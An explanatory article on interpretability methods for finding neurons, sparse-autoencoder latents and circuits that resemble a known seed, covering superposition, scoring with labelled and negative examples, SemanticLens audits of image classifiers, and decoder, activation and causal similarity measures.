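# Finding neurons, features and circuits that resemble known examples

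## What a search from known examples looks for

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Interpretability work often starts when a researcher notices that one part of a network is active whenever a text mentions a certain bridge, or collects a few prompts on which a chatbot behaves oddly. The researcher then wants to find every other part of the network related to the same thing. A search from known examples is a systematic way to do this. It starts from a seed, which is a known example of what the researcher is looking for and can be a part of the network, a set of inputs or a description in words. The search scores the other parts of the network by their similarity to the seed, then tests the high-scoring parts further. The parts being searched are all called components, whatever their kind.

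### Activations, neurons, heads and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the model then transforms these vectors in turn. The numbers at a given place in the network during one run are called its activations. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so activations have lengths and directions, and two sets of activations have an angle between them. Most measures of similarity use this geometry.

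The smallest component is the neuron, which computes a single number. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the vector of the current token. Heads and neurons both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which carries them to later layers. A circuit is a group of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

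### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that a component may represent, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. Many neurons represent more than one feature, which makes them harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

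The usual explanation begins with the hypothesis that a network represents features as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength on the current input. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more if they may overlap a little. Superposition is the use of these overlapping directions to represent more features than the network has dimensions.

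Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, reading the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the values of all three features exactly from two dimensions. But if all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, because any one sentence involves very few of the things a model can represent.

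A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can be at right angles and still each activate the same two neurons, if the features' directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Either way, a neuron used as the seed for a search may respond to several unrelated properties, and the components most similar to it may share the wrong one.

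### Sparse autoencoders and latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for pulling such mixtures apart. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each entry i of the dictionary:

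$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU is the rule already seen in the neuron, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Training pushes down the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total activity:

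$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i} \rVert\right]$$

The penalty makes the SAE represent each activation with few nonzero entries. Newer SAEs enforce this sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the 50 or 100 largest values, but they still have the same two halves.

Each of the F entries is a latent with two vectors. The encoder row determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A search can compare latents by either vector, and the two comparisons can give different results.

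Templeton and colleagues call these units "features", as many papers do. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features the model is thought to contain. The distinction matters here because latents and features do not match one to one. Shi and colleagues recount that Makelov and colleagues studied a simple binary feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model: the position of a name in a sentence. They found it spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. Someone who found one of these latents would have had only a small part of the answer, and no sign that the others existed.

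### Too many latents to read

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet came in three sizes, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active over a sample of ten million tokens. By that measure, about 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the latents were dead, respectively. The largest SAE still had nearly 12 million live latents, which would take one person about a century of full-time work to read through at one minute each.

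Those older dictionaries covered one layer in the middle of one model. Public suites since then have grown more in coverage than in width. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard widths are about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four chosen layers also have dictionaries of about a million. On the download page *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the developers recommend widths of about 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven models. The set for Qwen3.5-27B has about 80,000 latents in each of 64 layers, or about 5.2 million in total. SAEs have also been trained on larger models. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports training one on Kimi K2 Thinking,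 which has a trillion parameters.

Covering every layer is harder because neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they kept picking latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. Anyone who wants all the latents for a property therefore has to search dozens of dictionaries.

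A search that starts from a text instead of from the dictionary can still leave a lot to read. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, but texts have many tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson write that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or particular words. They tried training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. This greatly shortens the list but loses some detail. The averaged latents picked out the right turn from ten in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for latents computed token by token.

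### The steps of a search

Published searches differ in their details, and few of them include every step, but a complete one runs as follows.

1. Choose the seeds. One component or one prompt is enough to begin with. Several make it clearer what the examples share, and counterexamples make it clearer still.
2. Choose a similarity measure. It can compare the vectors of two components, the inputs on which they are active, or their effects on the model's output.
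3. Rank all the components by that measure. Those near the top are candidates: components that look right and that nobody has tested yet.
4. Set a threshold. Among millions of components some will score high by accident, so the cut-off has to come from a null baseline, meaning the scores to expect when there is no real relation.
5. Test the candidates. Some will share only a surface cue with the seed, such as a word or a format. Others will respond to the right inputs and yet do nothing, which ablation can reveal: the researcher switches the component off and looks for a change in the output. A candidate that lacks the property is a false match.
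6. Widen the set by using confirmed matches as new seeds. Each round carries a risk of drift, in which the set moves away from what the first seeds had in common.
7. Report the matches along with the threshold and the number of candidates that failed, since a list of successes alone gives no idea how reliable the search was.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a short version of this search in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from one exchange in which a user asks for a guide to hacking a computer system and the assistant declines. They passed the activations on the assistant's tokens through an SAE and ranked latents by how often and how strongly they were active there. Then they added the directions of selected latents to the model's activations to test whether it would start refusing other requests, including harmless ones. The model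 did start refusing them, which is better evidence than the ranking that the latents are for refusal, because a latent for apologies or computer security could have ranked just as high on a single exchange.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search did. Precision is the share of returned candidates that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct components that the search returned. Suppose a dictionary contains 20 latents for legal contracts. A strict search returns 10 latents, 8 of them for contracts, so its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/20. With a lower threshold, the search returns 40 latents, 16 of them for contracts. Recall doubles to 16/20, while precision halves to 16/40.

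Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses F1, among other measures, to grade how well one or five latents predict a concept. F1 can mislead when it is used to judge a search. Both contract searches have an F1 of 0.53, though most of the first search's results are right and most of the second's are wrong.

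A search of a large dictionary can have low precision even when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 12 million live latents are correct matches, and a search finds all of them but also accepts one in every 10,000 of the others. It returns about 1,200 false matches along with the 100 correct ones, so its precision is about 8 per cent.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many right components there are. Templeton and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they judged single latents. They had a language model grade about a thousand of a latent's activations to learn whether its concept was really present when the latent was active, but they found it harder to quantify how reliably the latent was active whenever the concept was present. A researcher with several known examples can estimate recall roughly by holding some back and counting how many the search recovers. This estimate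 will tend to be too high, since the examples people already know are likely to be the easy ones to find.

### An early search in AlexNet

Searches from a known component are older than SAEs. In *Tinkering Under the Hood*, Krishnan and Ramanan (2016) worked with AlexNet, an image classifier whose convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, slide small filters across a picture. They wanted to let users combine AlexNet's existing neurons into detectors for things it had no label for, such as a striped car. The hard part was finding those neurons, and they advised browsing conv5 or a higher layer at random until an interesting neuron appeared, then searching for neurons related to it.

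One of Krishnan and Ramanan's seeds was neuron 58 in conv5, which fires on images of vehicles. Its inputs come from conv4 and are never negative, so an input with a large positive weight pushes the neuron's activation up. The first search therefore picked the conv4 filter with the largest weight at each position in the neuron's window. The second search averaged the neuron's inputs over its 100 strongest activations and picked the conv4 filter with the highest average at each position.

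The two methods can give different results. A large weight identifies an input that would excite the neuron, but that input may rarely occur in pictures of vehicles. Averages show which filters are active when the neuron fires, but a filter that is active on nearly every picture will also have a high average.

To evaluate the detectors, Krishnan and Ramanan asked people who had not designed the queries to judge the top ten results for four combinations of neurons, one of them random. Precision was 0.40 if a result had to show every concept in the query and 0.93 if one concept was enough. The query for a striped car returned one in fourth place, but it also returned zebras. Subtracting the score of an animal-head detector improved the ranking.

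In both searches, "related" neurons were those connected to the seed or active together with it, and such neurons need not resemble it. The conv4 filters that feed neuron 58, for example, are components of a vehicle detector. Krishnan and Ramanan suggested that a search from a "face" neuron might lead to neurons for other body parts, which would help in building a detector of people but not in finding a second face neuron. Both methods would miss a second vehicle neuron in conv5, because they search only connected neurons in the layers above and below, and neurons within one layer of AlexNet are not connected to each other.

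## Starting from example inputs

Krishnan and Ramanan needed an interesting neuron before they could look for others, but researchers often have only inputs, such as a prompt, a few photographs, or a collection of texts sorted into two groups. They must first find the components that respond to these inputs. The simplest method takes one prompt and a few minutes of reading, while more demanding ones need thousands of labelled examples or a second neural network.

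### One prompt

Templeton and colleagues searched the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet mainly with prompts they had written for the purpose. In the simplest case they ran a single prompt through the model, picked a token and looked at the latents with the highest activations there. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five latents were active on:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
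2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five results are sensible, but few people would want them all. Someone studying how the model represents this bridge wants the first, while someone studying landmarks wants the fifth and perhaps the first. We can't tell from the prompt which results someone wants, because it mentions a landmark, a bridge and the word "bridge".

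The list was quick to read only because a language model had already written a short label for each latent. Without labels, the researcher has to look through examples for every latent. The order of the list can also mislead, since a strongly active latent may have little effect on the model's answer. In a prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, a latent for his team mattered to the answer but ranked only 70th by activation.

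### Several prompts and negative prompts

The latents that activate most strongly on a prompt often relate to its syntax, its punctuation or one of its words. Templeton and colleagues therefore used sets of prompts and kept only the latents that were active on every one. This works best if the prompts share little besides the property of interest. To get enough variety, they sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

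Requiring a latent to be active on all five example prompts removes almost all unrelated latents, but it can also remove many relevant ones. Suppose an unrelated latent is active on one prompt in ten, independently of the others. It passes the filter with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose a relevant latent is active on 80 per cent of the prompts that have the property. It passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the filter loses about two-thirds of the relevant latents. Requiring activity on at least four of the five prompts raises that pass rate to 74 per cent and still admits only about 46 in every 100,000 unrelated latents. The looser rule is usually better for anyone who wants a complete set.

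Templeton and colleagues often added negative prompts, which lack the property, and removed any latent that was active on them. Negative prompts mattered most for images, because one group of latents was strongly active on many pictures regardless of content. A single photograph of Taylor Swift was enough to filter these out. After removing every latent active on it, they found that the top latent for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the same as for the text prompt. The next two were for places in San Francisco and for the city's phone numbers, and the fourth was for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

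The San Francisco latents remained because nothing in the Taylor Swift photograph is related to the city. Adding another San Francisco landmark as a second negative would probably have removed them, but it might also have removed the bridge latent, which is weakly active on other landmarks in the city. In such cases, a threshold above zero works better than counting any activity as "active".

### Scores from labelled examples

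With more examples, a researcher can score each latent instead of keeping or dropping it. Templeton and colleagues did this once, with a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code. They fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies the activity of each latent by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "vulnerable" if the total is high enough. The weights show which latents help tell the two kinds of code apart. This led to a latent for security vulnerabilities. Although the search used only code, the latent was also active on pictures of people getting past security measures, so it is unlikely to detect some coding habit that the vulnerable examples happened to share.

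A simpler score needs no training. The difference in means compares a latent's average activation on the positive examples P with its average on the negative examples N:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_i(x)$$

Before using this formula, the researcher has to combine each latent's activations across the tokens of a text or the regions of an image into one number per input. *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which looks for latents that respond to signs of breast cancer, averages over every location in a mammogram, and then separately over the images with and without a finding such as a mass. Averaging suits a property that fills the input, but it dilutes one that appears in a single spot. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) instead takes the maximum over a text's tokens. The maximum picks up a brief mention,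 but longer texts have more chances to produce a high value. Cutting every text to at most 64 tokens, as that paper does, limits this problem.

The raw difference also favours latents whose activations are large. A latent that averages 44 on the positives and 40 on the negatives scores higher than one that averages 2 and 0, even if the second separates the groups perfectly and the first hardly separates them at all. Dividing the difference by the spread of the activations corrects for this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features* ranks latents by Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. From 1,000 texts with reasoning and 1,000 without, it keeps latents that pass a significance test and have a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example activates the latent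 more than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. These thresholds are low, and the latents that meet them are still only candidates.

### Sparse probes

If each latent is scored separately, the top-ranked latents may all detect the same thing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to a few latents. Because it weighs them together, it favours latents that add information the others lack.

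Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. One of their datasets consists of public comments at Californian council meetings, labelled civil or uncivil. They first discarded noisy latents and put the others on a common scale. They then kept the 16 to 256 latents with the largest difference in means, in either direction, and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and pushes most weights to zero. The remaining nonzero weights changed with the number of latents included, so they ranked each latent by its median position across all the fits. They made the final choice by hand because some of the top latents represented turns of phrase and others represented whole topics.

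Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used probes to decide how many latents a concept needs. He studied 20 kinds of object in the image generator SDXL. For each object, he ranked the latents by their share of the total activation on that object, minus their share on the other objects. He then used a binary search to find the smallest number of top latents, up to 64, from which a probe reached 95 per cent of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes, so it needs only a few probe fits. It requires no new images and took roughly 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some of the alternatives.

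Sparse probes work well for building a detector, but they are a poor way to collect everything that resembles a seed. If two latents respond to the same inputs, a probe needs only one of them, and the L1 penalty may drop the other. Baker's rule also stops once the selected latents are sufficient, even if many similar ones rank lower. A search for all the matches should therefore use the individual scores, with the probe as a check on them.

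### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Another way to score a latent is to treat it as a yes-or-no detector and count its mistakes. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, did this for broad concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week. They chose a threshold for each latent, counted every activation above it as a "yes", and compared the answers with the labels. There are four possible outcomes: true positives (tp), false positives (fp), true negatives (tn) and false negatives (fn). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them into one number:

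$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{tp \times tn - fp \times fn}{\sqrt{A \times |P| \times |N| \times I}}$$

Here |P| and |N| are the numbers of positive and negative examples, A is the number of examples on which the latent is active, and I is the number on which it is inactive. The MCC is 1 for a perfect detector, around 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Suppose a researcher tests a latent on 20 prompts about animals and 80 about other things:

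| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about animals | 16 (tp) | 4 (fn) |
| Other prompts | 8 (fp) | 72 (tn) |

The MCC is (16 × 72 − 8 × 4) / √(24 × 20 × 80 × 76), which is about 1,120 / 1,708, or 0.66. A second latent is active on all 20 animal prompts but also on 60 of the 80 others, as a latent for nouns might be. Its false positives lower its MCC to (20 × 20 − 60 × 0) / √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20), or 0.25.

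*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses F1 for the same purpose, assigning each human label the latent with the highest score. F1 leaves out true negatives, which makes it sensitive to the ratio of positive to negative examples. If 80 of 100 prompts are about animals, a latent that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, even though it doesn't separate animal prompts from the others. Its MCC is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. This difference matters to people who start from seeds because they tend to have many positive examples and few negative ones.

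Appapogu and colleagues tried nine thresholds for each latent and kept its best MCC. This penalizes latents less for being weakly active on related things, but it also makes high scores by luck more likely. They took the 16 latents with the highest scores and used between 1 and 16 of their decoder directions to steer the model towards the concept. On Gemma-3-1B these latents did poorly, with an overall score of 0.99 out of 2, compared with 1.59 for a method that finds directions from the differences between class averages.

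That result does not show that the MCC picked the wrong latents, because the better method also moved the model's activations towards the average activation for the concept, and the SAE method did not. When Appapogu and colleagues sampled random points around that average, with no special directions, they still reached 1.39. Someone who only wants to steer a small model may therefore get better results with the average of the positive activations than with latents. But the average does not identify any components, so a search for them still needs the individual scores.

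### SemanticLens: searching with a description

All these methods need inputs that have the property, and those that use labels need many. SemanticLens can search with just a few words or a single picture. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) developed it for image models in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. It uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into vectors in the same space, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the words "a dog". The search has four steps.

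1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crop each one to the part that the neuron responds to.
2. Pass the cropped images through CLIP and average the resulting vectors. The average, ϑₖ, stands for what neuron k responds to.
3. Pass the query through CLIP as well. It may be a word, a sentence, a picture or an average of several.
4. Rank the neurons by the cosine between ϑₖ and the query vector, minus the cosine between ϑₖ and a "null" vector.

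The cosine measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is then

$$a_k = \cos(\vartheta_{\text{query}}, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\text{null}}, \vartheta_k)$$

For text queries, Dreyer and colleagues put the concept into phrases such as "an image of a close up of" a thing. The null vector comes from the same phrases without the concept. Some neurons lie close to any phrase that mentions an image or a close-up, and subtracting each neuron's similarity to the null vector corrects for this. Suppose one neuron has a cosine of 0.26 with the query and 0.24 with the null vector, while another has 0.23 and 0.16. The first is closer to the query, but after the subtraction the second scores higher, at 0.07 to 0.02.

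Cropping the images in the first step addresses a weakness of scores based only on activations. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes are active on almost exactly the same photographs, because most faces have both. Labels for whole pictures therefore cannot separate the two neurons, but cropping leaves one set of images showing noses and the other showing eyes.

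#### Three searches in an image classifier

Dreyer and colleagues tried the method on ResNet50v2, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The neurons returned by a search for "person" included one for hijabs and one for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which would be hard to spot from its accuracy figures. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance. A search for "bioluminescence" found neurons for glowing organisms, a subject so specialised that nobody would have known in advance whether the network had neurons for it.

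A search always ranks some neuron first, even if the network has nothing like the query, so the best match may not be a good one. The search for "Hamburg" returned neurons that respond to harbours and ships, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a representation of the city. But a neuron for harbours anywhere in the world would probably have ranked just as high. They did set a minimum score when they labelled neurons from a fixed list of concepts, which was useful in one case because it showed that no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford.

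They also tested whether the words matched to neurons were right. For each word, they generated 40 new pictures and measured how strongly the neuron responded to them, on a scale where 0 is its weakest response to any word on the list and 1 its strongest. With the ImageNet class names, labels for ResNet50v2 scored 0.75 on average and random labels 0.06. With a longer list of parts, colours and textures, labels for an older network, VGG-13, scored 0.39 and random labels 0.21. Two methods that compare activation patterns scored 0.47 and 0.54 on that network. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that VGG neurons are harder to interpret. An average is a poor summary of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, because the average may fall between them without being close to any.

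#### The ox audit

The largest demonstration was an audit of how ResNet50v2 recognises an ox. Dreyer and colleagues listed what they expected to find, such as horns, hooves and grazing, and matched the neurons important for the "ox" class against the list. Some of these neurons matched the empty phrase at least as well as anything on the list. The researchers looked at the images for those neurons by hand and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

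They then made a list of valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and a list of spurious ones, such as "palm tree", "cart" and "indian person". They gave each important neuron two scores, one for its best match on each list. Several neurons matched the spurious list, including neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people.

To test whether these neurons affected the classifier's answers, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained the spurious things but no ox. When a picture contained only one of them, the network's "ox" output was nearly always lower than for real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. A second network, VGG-16, had no important palm-tree neuron, and replacing savanna with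 palm trees in the pictures affected it much less than it affected ResNet50v2. This is the audit's best evidence that the search had found something real, because the search correctly predicted a difference between two networks.

In the same kind of check on 26 other classes, every class had at least one important neuron that did not match a valid concept. For example, snow was important for the shovel class, and children were important for the screwdriver class.

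A search can also find real matches but miss too many others. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. When they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, but adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The network evidently had other ways of using redness. It became much less sensitive to such artefacts only after they retrained it on pictures with artefacts added at random.

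### How many seeds, and how varied

The number of seeds needed depends on what they are used for. One prompt is enough to check whether a dictionary contains anything relevant, and about five prompts with some negatives will usually produce a short list. Scoring latents on labelled data takes more, because one odd text can easily skew a latent's average over ten. Appapogu and colleagues had 100 sentences written for each animal, country or other entity. Dreyer and colleagues described neurons by their top images and found that about 20 images were enough in ResNet models and that adding more did not help. In VGG models, the labels were sometimes best with five images and got worse as more were added, probably because the later images had less in common.

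The variety of the examples matters at least as much as their number. A hundred prompts about dogs will lead to latents for dogs, even if the researcher had animals in mind. Appapogu and colleagues checked for this by holding out part of each concept, either a whole category such as mammals or a few entities from every category. A researcher can check a set of seeds the same way, by leaving out one kind of example, running the search, and seeing whether the latents it returns are active on the kind left out.

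They also cut each sentence off just before the word naming the animal or country and recorded the activation there. The model had to infer the word from a description, so the seeds did not favor latents that respond only to the word itself.

Keeping some examples back for a second test is also worthwhile, because when many thousand latents are ranked on one sample, the top score is partly luck. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one set of detector events and scores them again on another. Baker split his data by image, so patches of the same image never appeared in both sets.

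### Which negatives to use

Each kind of negative removes some unwanted latents and leaves others in place.

| Negative examples | Latents they remove | Latents they can leave in |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated input in the same format | Those for the format, such as any photograph | Those for the topic or the place |
| The rest of the same picture | Those for background and style | Those for things attached to the object |
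| Examples of closely related properties | Those for the whole family of properties | Those for quirks of the seeds |
| Examples matched on measured quantities | Those for the quantities | Those for anything nobody measured |

Baker used the second kind. He outlined each object with a segmentation model, then took positives from inside the outline and negatives from outside it. Both came from the same picture and so shared a prompt and style, which meant a probe could not tell them apart by style. But a latent for saddles could still be mistaken for a latent for horses if most of the horses wore saddles.

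*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) looks for latents that represent particular relations in reasoning by comparing texts that have the target relation with both background texts and texts that have other relations. It takes the share of target texts on which a latent is active and subtracts either the share for background texts or the highest share for any other relation, whichever is larger. A latent that is active on 70 per cent of the target texts, 5 per cent of the background texts and 60 per cent of the texts with some other relation scores only 0.10. Against background texts alone, it would have scored 0.65 and looked like an excellent match.

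Matching takes the most work because someone must first measure the confounding quantities. The neutrino study paired positive and negative events with similar values of five such quantities, including the number of light pulses and the total charge in the detector. If one type of event tends to be bright, a latent that only tracks brightness can look like a latent for that type. It can't distinguish the types among equally bright events, and the study kept only the latents whose AUC stayed above the threshold on the matched events.

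Negatives can also be too close to the seeds. If the seeds are pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and the negatives are pictures of other bridges, the search will discard every latent for bridges in general. This is a problem unless the researcher is only interested in that landmark, so the researcher has to decide whether the seeds represent the Golden Gate Bridge or bridges in general before choosing the negatives.

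## Measuring how alike two components are

Once example inputs have led to one good component, a researcher can use that component to search for others like it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a researcher might compare: the latents' decoder directions, their activations across inputs, their effects on the model's output, and written descriptions of them. Two latents can match closely on one of these and not at all on another, so the choice of measure largely determines what a search returns.

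### Three formulas

Take two latents, j and k, from the same place in a model. As before, f_j(x) is the activation of latent j when the model's activation vector is x. Let d_j be its decoder direction, rescaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions, which for vectors of length 1 is simply their inner product:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

Activation similarity ignores the directions and compares how active the two latents are on each input:

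$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over inputs. Activations are never negative, so the result ranges from 0, for latents that are never active together, to 1, for latents whose activations are always in the same ratio.

Causal similarity compares what happens when the researcher ablates each latent. Let G be the rest of the model, which turns x into an output such as the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Removing latent j's contribution changes the output by

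$$e_j(x) = G\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G(x)$$

and the similarity of two latents is

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

This ranges from −1, for opposite effects, to 1. All three formulas are cosines, taken between two directions, two lists of activations, or two lists of changes in the output.

### An example with five inputs

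Suppose a seed and two candidates have these activations:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the seed and A, the products of the activations add up to 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The squared activations add up to 5 for each latent, so the activation similarity is 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.8. For the seed and B, every product is zero, so the similarity is zero. It would still be zero if B's decoder direction were identical to the seed's, but a search by decoder cosine would then rank B first with a score of 1.

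### Why the measures can disagree completely

A case like B can occur even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity in such an SAE can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse.

For the first case, suppose the model's activation is always a positive multiple z of a single direction g. One latent is active when z is at most 2, and another is active when z is greater than 2. Both add a multiple of g, so their decoder similarity is 1. They are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

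In the reverse case, two latents are active on exactly the same inputs but add perpendicular vectors. For example, the activation might always be z times the sum of two perpendicular directions, with one latent supplying each direction at strength z.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a pair of latents close to the first case in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and their decoder cosine was 0.74. In a sample of tokens, the first was active on 316 and the second on 57, but only 7 tokens activated both. Zhang and Wang also added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the logit of the same test word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the cosine between the two sets of effects was 0.94.

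Zhang and Wang call it sharding when an SAE splits a concept, such as colour, into several latents that add nearly the same direction in different contexts. Only one latent needs to be active at a time, so the split doesn't reduce sparsity. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 per cent of pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places. Searching on activations alone would therefore miss many of the latents for colour.

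### How effects depend on activations

The causal similarity of the seed and B is also 0. On every input at least one of the two latents is inactive, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so each product in the average is zero. The formula counts only the effects that latents have where they are naturally active. The experiment with "the" and "whose" could find nearly the same effect for two latents that were rarely active together because it added their directions by hand in the same places.

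For latents that are active together, Suvorikova and colleagues derive a simple relation from an approximation. If an ablation is small, the output changes roughly in proportion to it. The Jacobian J is the matrix that contains the rates of change, one for each pair of an output number and an activation number. With it, the effect of an ablation becomes

$$e_j(x) \approx -f_j(x)\,J d_j$$

Now suppose that J is the same for every input. The vectors Jd_j and Jd_k are then constants, so they come out of the averages, and what remains is a product of two familiar quantities:

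$$s^{\mathrm{lin}}_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

The second factor is a transformed decoder cosine, which compares the decoder directions after the rest of the model has acted on them. Since no cosine is larger than 1, the linearised causal similarity cannot exceed the activation similarity. For example, if the seed and A have an activation similarity of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.9, their causal similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

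The transformed cosine can be very different from the ordinary one. Suppose two decoder directions share a large common part and differ only in a small part, which is +0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other, relative to the common part. Their cosine is 0.98. If the later layers ignore the common part, only the opposite small parts affect the output, so the transformed cosine is −1. With such a direction, A would have a causal similarity of −0.8 to the seed. It would be active on the same inputs and point almost the same way, yet push the output in the opposite direction. Conversely, perpendicular directions can have identical effects if the later layers respond only to the component along their sum.

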